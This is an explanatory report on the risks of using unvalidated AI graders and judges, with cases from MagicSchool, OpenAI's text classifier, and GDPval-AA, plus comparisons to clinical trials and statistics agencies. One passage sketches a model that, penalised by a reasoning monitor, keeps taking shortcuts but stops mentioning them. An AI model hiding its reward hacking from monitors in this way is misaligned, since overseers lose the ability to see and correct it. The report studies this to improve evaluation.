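Nobody knows which row applies to an unvalidated red-teamer. If it is the last one, the team has learned almost nothing from the search, even from thousands of attempts. More attempts help only if they are different enough to reach faults that the earlier ones missed.

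A team can estimate the detection rate by running the red-teamer on models with known faults. The estimate may be too high if developers planted the faults for the test, since a fault that somebody knows how to plant is probably easier to find than one that nobody has thought of.

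## What happened when unvalidated evaluators were put to use

Public records describe a few AI evaluators whose outputs people used before anyone had tested them against human labels: graders at a school software company, a detector of AI-written text, and a leaderboard's AI judges. These cases became public because something went wrong or somebody objected. Most companies don't publish what happens to their internal graders, so these cases can't show how often early use causes trouble.

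### MagicSchool's false flags

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners for teachers and chatbots for students. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 model graders that each check the tools' responses for one fault, such as ignoring a student in crisis, stating something false or breaking off halfway. Each grader returns a pass or a fail, with a reason.

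The graders' verdicts go to dashboards, product comparisons, launch checks and a queue that analysts read. A separate moderation system, not the graders, blocks responses and alerts teachers.

As real failures became rare, false flags came to make up most of the queue. The team had a second model re-examine 140,000 flagged failures from 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and it confirmed only 6% of them. The second model could also have been wrong, but when the team later checked the graders' flags on 2,482 invented test cases, an even smaller share were correct.

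Rohlfs and colleagues then changed the graders and ran them on the same cases. They also tested the graders on a separate set of 570 invented severe failures.

| | Original graders | Revised graders |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by grader | 73% to 100% | 100% |

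The two precision figures were measured differently. For the original flags, the team used fixed rules to dismiss common types of false flag, and people judged the rest. People judged all 88 later flags. The rules may have dismissed some correct flags, which would help explain why the original graders seem to have found fewer real failures than the stricter ones. But even if the original flags had included all 43 failures confirmed later, their precision would have been only about 1%.

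Much of the noise came from a few graders. The published flag rates imply that the two graders for shallow answers and signs of AI-style writing produced 61% of the original flags. The four graders for the most serious faults produced about 100 of the 4,002. Hiding the two noisiest graders until they were fixed would have removed most of the queue and none of the safety flags. This is a good reason to decide separately for each evaluator whether to show its provisional outputs.

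The main drawback of early use was the time it took from analysts. Rohlfs and colleagues do not give a total, but spending one minute on each of the 140,000 failures would take over 2,300 hours. Early use also caused false alarms about the products. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate before they could rule out a real decline. The company had a similar problem with the moderation system that alerts teachers. Rohlfs said in Anthropic's customer interview *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations* that educators stop treating a tool as a meaningful signal if it flags too much normal content.

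### What MagicSchool changed

The team made three changes. It ran 16 of the graders three to five times on each response and reported a failure only if the response failed every time. It chose a judge model separately for each grader. It rewrote many of the scoring instructions so that doubtful or minor faults would pass. For example, the sycophancy grader used to fail responses that had three phrases of excessive praise close together. It now fails a response only if there are at least five and the praise is unmistakable and crowds out the teaching.

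Judging by the team's records, the new instructions probably helped most. For three of the most serious faults, going from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40%. If the judge had failed each of those responses on half of its runs, the reduction would have been 75%. Most of the flags therefore probably came from responses that the judge failed almost every time, and repeating a judge removes only its random errors.

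Requiring all runs to agree also misses some real failures. If a judge detects a failure on 80% of its runs, a panel of five runs will miss it about two times in three. The team records split verdicts outside the main queue. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this acceptable for an offline tool but not for live moderation.

Precision also rose because the graders now look for a narrower set of faults. Narrowing the set was legitimate because the team first wrote down what decision each grader was supposed to inform. But some responses with minor faults now count as passes, so the two precision figures are for slightly different tasks.

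### What the synthetic tests leave unproved

Nobody knows how many real failures the revised graders miss. The team did not label the test cases one by one, so the 2,410 unflagged cases could include real failures.

The perfect score on severe failures is weak evidence about this. The team designed those cases to be unmistakable and dropped any borderline ones. For most graders, it also kept only cases that several language models had recognized as failures, which would remove those that models find hard. The original graders caught nearly all the severe cases too, so scores on them can't distinguish a useful grader from one whose flags are almost always wrong. Some graders were tested on only 12 cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

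The severe cases were more useful for rejecting bad changes. The team rejected one softer version of the student-safety instructions because the evaluator using it passed a response that answered a distressed student's academic question but ignored the distress.

Precision in real use is also unknown. The team tuned the graders on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them. The responses came directly from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than from MagicSchool's products, and 12 of the 21 revised graders run on that same model, which may overrate its own writing. The two graders that check for malformed and cut-off responses produced 30 of the 43 correct flags. The other 19 graders raised 58 flags, of which 13 (22%) were correct.

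The team used the false flags from early use to find which instructions were too strict and revise the graders. It also learned that five other graders, which check whether a response follows every instruction, were not worth deploying yet, because even their best versions flagged 2% to 21% of the test cases.

But the team could have learned most of this from a hidden run. Only 0.6% of the flags were correct, so reading 100 at random would have revealed the problem before any went to analysts and product teams. The people who build a grader need to see its early outputs, but that doesn't justify sending them to everyone else.

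### A detector released with its error rates

Analysts at MagicSchool worked for months with graders whose precision nobody had measured, whereas users of OpenAI's AI text classifier had its error rates from the first day. The classifier estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. It did not evaluate an AI system in the usual sense, but it is a well-documented case of a company releasing a scoring classifier that it knew was weak.

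OpenAI announced its classifier for AI-written text on January 31, 2023, two months after it launched ChatGPT. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labeled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones as "likely AI-written".

Suppose a college checks 1,000 essays, 200 of which are AI-written, and the classifier has the same error rates on them. It would flag 52 AI-written essays and 72 student-written ones, so most of the flags would be wrong. The absence of a flag would also mean little, because about 17% of the unflagged essays would be AI-written, compared with 20% of all the essays.

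OpenAI clearly warned users not to make its classifier their primary basis for a decision. It also said that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and could be confident and wrong. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, repeated the main warning to the Associated Press, saying that the classifier "shouldn't be solely relied upon when making decisions" (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023, *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*).

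In the same article, a technology specialist for a Maryland school district said he expected districts like his to unblock ChatGPT eventually, especially once OpenAI's detection service was available. By OpenAI's own figures, that service would miss about three quarters of AI-written text. He was giving an opinion, not announcing a policy, but his comment shows how a tool's availability can influence a decision even when the tool is too inaccurate to justify it.

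There is little evidence about how teachers used this classifier. Gauer (2023) interviewed a student at the University of California, Davis, for *Student, faculty discuss the use of AI detectors at universities*. The student was under investigation for allegedly using ChatGPT on an assignment. The student's sister had tested GPTZero, a different detector, on 247 documents and reported that it wrongly flagged 40% of them, including a chapter of Genesis. The test was informal, and she may have picked texts that were likely to fool the detector. The article does not establish which detector, if any, led to the accusation.

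Critics could at least cite the published error rate. A parent told Gauer that OpenAI's detector had a false-positive rate of 8% (the actual figure was 9%) and warned that universities might reject thousands of honest applicants if they ran every admissions essay through such detectors. When a company releases a weak evaluator without error rates, that objection is much harder to raise.

Times Higher Education reported that universities had embraced other detectors and that one from Turnitin, a company known for plagiarism checks, had processed 65 million essays in three months. If students had written most of those essays themselves, even a false-positive rate of 1% would mean several hundred thousand were wrongly flagged.

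OpenAI withdrew its classifier on July 20, 2023, less than six months after launch, because of its "low rate of accuracy". OpenAI had published that accuracy at launch. It said it was releasing the classifier to find out whether imperfect detectors are useful, but the withdrawal notice contains no answer to that question and no advice about texts the classifier had already labeled.

### From GDPval to GDPval-AA

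OpenAI was more cautious with its GDPval grader in September 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues labeled it experimental, published its agreement rate and known weaknesses, and kept experts' comparisons as the primary measure. When the team tried to improve GPT-5's work with a better prompt, it measured the gain by human preference.

Expert grading is too slow for a leaderboard that constantly adds new models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built its own version of the benchmark, called GDPval-AA. It ran models on the public tasks and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro choose the better of two submissions. According to *GDPval-AA v2*, a history of the benchmark on systems-analysis.ru, GDPval-AA was the centerpiece of a major revision of the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. The revised index launched in January 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

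The benchmark converts the judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, a scale developed for chess. By the usual formula, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of leading models and set human performance at 1,000 points. The new version made up 20% of the index, more than any other test. By November, the company had moved it out of the index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists version 2.1 among the additional evaluations and names GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 as its three judges.

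The company samples one judge from the panel for each comparison instead of having the judges vote, and it always sends tasks with audio or video to Gemini. Sampling spreads out the biases of the three models, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable.

Artificial Analysis seems to have removed GDPval-AA from the index because its tasks are public, not because it lost confidence in AI judges. In its September revision, it wanted more private test sets to stop developers from gaming the results. It added AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work that also relies on AI judges and now makes up 15% of the index.

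### How well Artificial Analysis checked its judges

Artificial Analysis did test whether its judge, Gemini 3 Pro, favored models from its own family. According to the notes to *Artificial Analysis: The Independent Ratings Agency of AI*, a podcast interview with the company's George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, extensive testing found no sign of self-preference.

The later rankings are also somewhat reassuring, because self-preference alone can't explain them. In late November 2026, a Claude model was first on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, but models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, neither of which had a model on the panel, were within 10 points of it. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, although an OpenAI model was one of the judges.

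Judges on a panel can still share a bias, such as one toward polished formatting, and only a comparison with human experts would reveal it. The history by systems-analysis.ru gives no rate of agreement between GDPval-AA's judges and experts. The 66% agreement rate it cites when discussing the weaknesses of automated grading is for OpenAI's grader, a different tool.

Artificial Analysis does check some of its graders against people. In August 2026, it replaced the graders on three other tests with a model it had chosen partly for "strong agreement with human judgment". Most models' index scores moved by less than a point. That is encouraging, but at least two of those tests ask factual or academic questions, and checking an answer to such a question is easier than deciding which of two business presentations is better.

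The human baseline made it more important to know how often the judges agreed with experts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,638 when the June version launched. By the usual formula, the judges would prefer its work to a human expert's more than 97% of the time. That might be true of short, well-specified tasks, but it is a very strong claim to make when the judges' rate of agreement with experts is unknown.

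A rough calculation suggests that GDPval-AA's AI judges may favor models more than human graders do. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have scores on both the original scale and the June scale, and their original scores are 252 and 238 points higher. Adding the average difference to the human baseline's June score puts the baseline at about 1,245 on the original scale. GPT-5 scored 1,294 on that scale, which gives it an expected win rate of about 57% against the experts. OpenAI's human graders preferred GPT-5's work to an expert's only about 39% of the time.

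The gap could have other causes. Artificial Analysis ran the models with its own tools, which may have helped GPT-5 produce better files, and it changed its judges and time limits between versions. A direct test would settle the question. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert review takes 109 minutes on average and costs $86 in wages, so 200 blind expert comparisons would cost about $17,000.

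According to gentic.news, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, argued that GDPval-AA "tells us nothing" because one AI model judges others on public questions. After the June revision, he also objected that it was unclear what the human score meant, according to Blockchain News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions*.

"Nothing" is too strong. GDPval-AA put GPT-4o far below GPT-5, as OpenAI's experts had, and even a mediocre judge can separate models that far apart if it makes enough comparisons. His objection is stronger for close rankings and for claims about human experts. Using public questions is a separate problem, because developers could train on them whether people or models do the grading.

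Artificial Analysis never used OpenAI's experimental grader for GDPval-AA. It chose its own judges openly, published the method and revised it, so this is not a clear case of silent promotion. But it is hard to find evidence that those judges had passed a check against experts before their verdicts made up a fifth of a widely read index.

### How a score loses its caveats

None of these organizations concealed how its evaluator worked. People tended to leave out the caveats later, when they renamed the scores, converted them or combined them with others.

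On June 3, 2026, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard had a section headed "GDPval", which reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score "on GDPval". Other headings on the same page used the name GDPval-AA. A reader who knew OpenAI's GDPval benchmark could easily have assumed, mistakenly, that human experts had given the score.

A change of units can have the same effect. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a news article about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that the model "achieved 40 percent" on GDPval-AA. The figure is probably a converted Elo rating, but most readers would take it to mean that the model did 40% of the tasks well. In June, Artificial Analysis converted GDPval-AA ratings for its index by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, which turns 1,300 into 40%. A figure converted this way depends on where the company set the ends of the scale, so it is not a share of tasks.

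The index combines tests that a program can check with tests that a model judges, and the total doesn't show which are which. Combining scores also reduces the effect of each error. With a weight of 20%, a bias of 100 Elo points would change a model's index score by one point. That hardly matters when choosing between a leading model and a weak one, but it could reverse the order of two close rivals. The index also used the rating each model had when the company added it, so it would not reflect later changes, such as the fall in Claude Fable 5's live rating from 1,818 to about 1,756 within weeks of the June launch.

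Thresholds turn uncertain estimates into something people can act on. OpenAI's classifier reported its estimate as one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. In the example with 1,000 essays, only 42% of the flagged essays were AI-written, although a teacher who saw "likely" would reasonably think that the essay was more likely than not to be AI-written. Setting human performance at 1,000 Elo points also creates a threshold, and readers may conclude that every model above it does better work than a professional.

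Each of these changes can be reasonable, since readers need short names and an index needs a common unit. The process is hard to notice because nobody making such a change has to decide that the evaluator is good enough for the new use. The original warning may still be on the evaluator's page, but people who see only the final number have no reason to look for it.

### When a score becomes a training signal

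There is also a risk that a team's software could send a score to a training run, putting it to a new use without anyone reading it. This did not happen in any of the cases above.

Suppose a grader reads the reasoning a model writes while working toward an answer and flags every mention of a shortcut. Before training, the model takes shortcuts on 20 of 100 tasks and mentions 15 of them. The team then uses the flags as a penalty in training. Afterwards, the model takes 18 shortcuts but mentions only 3. Flags have fallen by 80%, but shortcuts by only 10%.

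The grader in this example detects every shortcut that the model mentions, both before and after training, but the model has learned to mention fewer of them. A check against human labels before training would not reveal this, so validating a grader for monitoring is not enough to validate it for training.

A warning label such as "experimental" would not stop an unvalidated score from affecting a training run. Labels can only help by making people more careful, and in training the score changes the model directly, without anyone reviewing it first. To prevent this, a team has to control where its software sends the score.

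## How clinical trials, official statistics and AI guidelines treat provisional results

Medicine and official statistics have had rules for decades about who may see a result before anyone has confirmed it. Clinical trials keep early results from almost everyone, while statistical agencies deliberately publish early figures. Their reasons help explain when a team should hide an unvalidated evaluator's scores and when it can safely show them.

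### Sealed results in clinical trials

A large drug trial can run for years, and somebody has to check along the way that the drug is not doing harm. In 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on the independent data monitoring committees that do this. A committee compares the treatment groups at planned intervals and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The doctors who treat the patients and the company that pays for the trial do not see the comparison. They can discuss enrollment or missing data with the committee, because those figures don't reveal which treatment is ahead.

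Early results in clinical trials are kept secret mainly because people who know them can affect the later results. A doctor who thinks the new drug works better than the placebo may stop enrolling patients because they could be given the placebo, and a company may alter the trial's design to suit the early results.

Another reason to limit early looks is that each one raises the chance of a false positive. If a drug does nothing and researchers test for a difference at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as they find one, their chance of a false positive is about 14%. Trials therefore set a stopping rule in advance. Under a common rule that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming devised in 1979, researchers can declare a difference at the first of five looks only if the p-value is below about 0.000005, and at the last only if it is below about 0.041, which keeps the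 overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

A team that validates a grader can make the same mistake. Suppose the target is 85% agreement with human labels, and the grader's true agreement is 80%. The grader has about a 13% chance of reaching the target on 100 labels. Also checking after the first 20 labels, and stopping there if the grader passes, raises that chance to over 40%.

A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave shows how releasing early results can damage a study. The trial tested whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in about 8,900 patients. At the first planned analysis, the drug group had suffered 35 of these events and the placebo group 59. The FDA wanted this analysis only to rule out a doubling of the risk. In March 2015, the drug's maker, Orexigen, disclosed the figures in connection with a patent, as evidence that the drug protected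 the heart. By the halfway point, the totals were 90 and 102, as Nissen and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2016. The drug group had therefore suffered more events than the placebo group since the first analysis, 55 compared with 43. The trial's leaders ended it early because of the disclosure, so it never gave a final answer.

The first result was good enough for the FDA's purpose but misleading when Orexigen used it for its own. This is the same problem as silent promotion, except that Orexigen acted openly.

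Keeping early trial results secret is an established rule, but systematic evidence that it works is limited. In 1987, Green, Fleming and O'Fallon compared matched cancer trials from two research groups, one of which restricted early results to a monitoring committee. The other group's trials had more problems with falling enrollment and ending prematurely, though the groups may have differed in other ways. The evidence that early results mislead is stronger. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that did not. They estimated that a treatment that reduced risk by 20% in the completed trials would appear to reduce it by about 43% in the trials that stopped early.

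In a clinical trial, the team doesn't see the results, but an outside committee does and can stop the trial if patients are dying. A hidden run of an AI evaluator also keeps its scores secret but often has no such committee, so the scores may sit in a database that nobody reads. A team could add a similar check by having someone with no part in the release decision read the flagged transcripts and report any serious fault they confirm. The scores would stay hidden, and missed warnings would do less harm.

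The comparison with clinical trials is weaker in other respects. A clinical trial has a planned end, but a grader's trial period has one only if someone sets it. Deaths and heart attacks are also easier to count than sycophantic answers, because people may never agree about which answers were sycophantic. A drug stays the same throughout its trial, whereas a developer may replace both the grader and the model it grades before the labels are ready.

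### Silent trials of medical AI

In a hospital's silent trial, a model scores current patients, but clinicians don't see the scores. Researchers later compare the scores with the patients' diagnoses.

*The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial of a model that a Toronto team had built to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. In development, the model's AUC was 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of giving a higher score to a random infant with an obstruction than to a random infant without one. In the silent trial, the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The team found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After corrections, the model's AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

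No clinician acted on the useless predictions, and the team learned what to fix. This is only one team's account of its own model, but the benefit is hard to dispute because the earlier test had shown no sign of the failure.

Hospitals don't always validate a prediction model before using it. Hundreds of US hospitals had access to a sepsis warning model from the software company Epic before Wong and colleagues (2021) published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63 in that test, although Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

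A silent trial can't show how clinicians would respond to the scores. That takes a further experiment in which some clinicians see the scores and others don't, like the one Cusacovich and colleagues ran with family doctors.

It also relies on the true outcome becoming known without extra work. Surgery and later scans reveal whether an infant's kidney was obstructed, but normal operations don't reveal whether a transcript was deceptive. A team that stores a grader's scores for six months won't learn how accurate the grader is unless it also pays for labels.

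Companies with many users can sometimes also get outcomes from A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends running a judge on data from these tests to check whether the version it preferred also did better with users. If the judge's scores improved but users' behavior did not, the judge is measuring something other than what matters to users. This works for recommendations, but it would be a poor test of a safety grader, because users may like flattery and the worst failures are too rare to show up in an average.

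### Early figures in official statistics

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes its first estimate of economic growth about a month after a quarter ends, while some of the source data is still missing. It revises the figure in each of the next two months and again in later years. The typical revision to the annualized growth rate is about 0.6 percentage points by the third estimate and more than one point in the long run.

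British statistics producers use the label "official statistics in development" for figures whose methods are still being tested. The label replaced "experimental statistics" in 2023. Producers publish these figures partly so that users can comment before the methods are final.

Publishing early estimates of a quarter's economic growth makes sense because the quarter is already over, so the estimate can't change the growth it measures. Publishing interim results from a drug trial could affect the outcome, because half the patients may not have enrolled yet. Central banks also have to set interest rates whether or not the data is complete, and without the early estimate they would rely on something worse. Releasing the figure to everyone at once stops insiders from trading on it and ministers from choosing a convenient day to publish it.

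Galvão and Mitchell (2023) showed members of the British public early estimates of economic growth, with and without information about their uncertainty. Most people already understood that the figures were uncertain. Putting numbers on the uncertainty brought their expectations closer to the real size of the errors and did not reduce their trust in the statistics office. This worked better than most warning labels on AI advice have, probably because people learned how large the errors tend to be.

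The Bank of England, an expert user of official statistics, expects growth figures to be revised, so its growth charts have long shown a range of possible values for past quarters as well as future ones.

Publishing early figures can still damage trust. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its job-growth estimates every month and says so in advance. In August 2025, it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump alleged, without evidence, that the figures had been rigged, and fired the head of the agency the same day.

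An established statistic can also become provisional. In October 2023, Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended estimates from its Labour Force Survey because too few people were answering it. When the estimates returned in February 2024, they were labelled "in development", although the survey was decades old. AI evaluators need a similar way to lose validated status, because a validated grader can become unreliable when the model it grades changes. The survey also shows the risk of using such labels without an end date, since its planned replacement slipped by at least two years.

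Economic estimates differ from AI evaluators' outputs mainly in that they are revised on a schedule, as fuller data such as tax records arrives. After decades of revisions, anyone can look up how wrong the first estimate usually is. A new grader has no such history, and no fuller data will arrive unless the team pays for it. When OpenAI released its GDPval grader, it published the grader's agreement rate, which was closer to statisticians' practice than just labeling the grader "experimental" would have been.

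The other difference is that showing a grader's scores can change what the team is measuring. Reviewers who see the scores may copy them into their labels, and a developer who trains on them changes the model. The openness of official statistics is therefore a better guide for sharing scores on a finished batch of outputs with people who will not label those outputs than for showing scores to reviewers.

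### What guidance for AI judges covers

AI evaluators have no rules for provisional results as well established as those in clinical trials and official statistics. Much of the recent advice concerns how to validate an evaluator, and less of it covers who may use the scores before validation is complete.

*Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a Google guide for web developers published by Chrome for Developers, tells readers who have built an initial judge that they "can't trust it yet". It advises them to label 30 to 50 examples, revise the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with people on, say, 85% of them, and then test it on 20 new examples.

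Having an exit test is clearly better than having none, but this one is too weak for anything important. If the judge gets 17 of the 20 new examples right, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate runs from 62% to 97%. A judge that is right 70% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting at least 17 right.

The mix of examples is another problem. The guide suggests about 20 failures and 10 passes, to help developers make the judge better at catching failures. A judge that catches 19 of the 20 failures and accepts 7 of the 10 good outputs scores 87%, which meets the target. If its error rates were the same in real use and only 5% of outputs were failures, about 14% of its flags would be correct.

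Chehbouni and colleagues include a pilot stage, called prototyping, in *LLJ Cards*. A team tries out the judge on a small set of random and difficult cases, tests its validity and reliability, and records any change to the criteria. One question asks what the stopping criterion was, so a team that answers has to say why it considered the judge good enough. It would be better to ask for the criterion before the pilot starts, as is done in clinical trials. Another question covers plans for maintaining or retiring judges used in changing environments.

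The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft advice on automated benchmark tests in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union. It advises evaluators to check a judge's outputs against human judgments on a representative sample, and to keep the data they use to adjust a test separate from the data they use for the reported result.

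The most useful advice in NAAIMES on provisional outputs is to tag each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. If the tag stays with the score, someone who finds a provisional score months later can tell that it was never a final result. But NAAIMES does not cover red-teaming or the interpretation of results, where an early score is most likely to mislead.

Neither NAAIMES nor the main text of *LLJ Cards* sets a date when a validation expires or names who may approve a judge for a new use. NAAIMES comes closest in its glossary, which describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators who preregister get approval for their experiments and draft reports before they start work on the model, but the glossary doesn't specify whose approval they need.

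Researchers often extend a judge to new uses without any such decision. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used AI judges in several languages or in languages with little training data. Eight did not check their judges against human or reference labels. One of these used a judge for Arabic based on results in English. Another assumed that a judge's preferences in 18 languages were correct. One paper that did check its judge against people had built it for five languages but tested it only in English, where a check was least needed.

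The review ends with a checklist for authors, which covers whether they validated the judge in each language and whether they clearly state where they did not. A list of unvalidated uses is harder to misread than a general label such as "provisional", and it would work equally well for types of harm or model families.

Google published a method for auditing judges in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that it involves testing whether a judge repeats its scores, measuring agreement with experts after correcting for chance, and using several judges. Google suggests that comparing at least two models can help reveal declining quality without immediate human review. This comparison would catch a judge that drifts away from the others, but not errors the judges share, which the earlier evidence suggests are common.

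Netflix has one of the most complete public routines for checking an AI judge. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese article about a post on the company's engineering blog, the judge checks the short explanations that accompany film recommendations. Experts define a good explanation, and people label examples and give their reasons. Netflix then tunes the judge until its output matches both the verdicts and the reasons. Once the judge is in use, people rescore about 300 items a week, and the team retunes it if it drifts. Another model can propose changes to the scoring instructions, but a person has to approve them first.

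If agreement is normally 90%, a weekly sample of 300 gives a margin of error of about 3.4 points. A sudden drop of 10 points would be obvious, but a decline of a point or two would take months to confirm. The company gives no figures on how well the routine works.

| Guidance or practice | Before validation | Later checks | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome for Developers | Do not trust the judge until it passes | None specified | Nobody named |
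| Chehbouni and colleagues | Pilot stage with recorded tests | Plans to maintain or retire the judge | Nobody named |
| NAAIMES | Separate data, tagged logs | Periodic human review | Nobody named |
| Netflix, according to FORSMILE | Human labels and tuning | About 300 items a week | People approve changes to the instructions |

Spotify comes closest to a rule about how people may use early scores. Its engineers accept quick tests for choosing what to try next but want rigorous tests for deciding what to ship. Because this limits how people use scores but not whether they see them, it depends on people remembering which kind of test produced a score.

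### Results that may only add caution

Clinical trial monitoring committees commonly need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. A team could apply the same principle to an unvalidated AI evaluator by using its results to justify more caution but never less. For example, the team could add a test when the evaluator flags a problem, but would not cancel a test because the evaluator flagged nothing.

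Anthropic did something similar on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These include security measures meant to make the model harder to steal and filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as people who had only the internet. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

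The evidence came from many tests, some of them with people, so Anthropic was not relying on one untested grader. Its approach to doubt still applies to such graders. The company added protection without waiting for proof, but would have wanted better evidence before going without it.

False alarms have drawbacks too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filters increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million requests, and computing costs by about 24%. Withholding the model altogether would have had far greater drawbacks. These are modest for protection against a catastrophe, partly because the filters target a narrow set of topics.

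How reliable a flag has to be depends on what people do about it. A precaution that fully prevents a loss is worth taking when the chance that the flag is correct exceeds its cost divided by the loss. An audit that costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100 is worthwhile if more than 10% of flags are correct. A delay that costs 50 units and prevents the same loss is worthwhile if more than 50% are correct. The example grader, with a precision of 30%, would justify the audit but not the delay. MagicSchool's original graders, with a precision of 0.6%, would have justified only a precaution that cost less than a 160th of the loss.

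False alarms also add up across graders. Suppose a company has 21 unvalidated graders, each of which wrongly flags 10% of sound models. If their errors are independent and any one grader can delay a release, 89% of sound models will be delayed. People would soon start overriding the graders, so the rule would no longer protect anyone.

The more cautious choice isn't always clear. Blocking a chatbot's reply may be unsafe if a student in crisis is waiting for it. Delaying a new model because of a provisional flag keeps the old one in use, and the old one may be worse.

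Whether an evaluator adds or removes caution also depends on what would have happened without it. Netflix discards an explanation if there is any doubt about it, which does little harm because viewers only lose a sentence. But explanations that pass reach viewers without anyone reading them first. The evaluator therefore adds caution if the alternative is showing every explanation unchecked, but removes some if the alternative is having people read them all. A team that adopts a one-way rule has to write down which checks it would do without an evaluator, and keep doing them. Otherwise it may gradually drop those checks because the evaluator seems to cover them, and would then be less careful when there is no flag, which the rule was meant to prevent.
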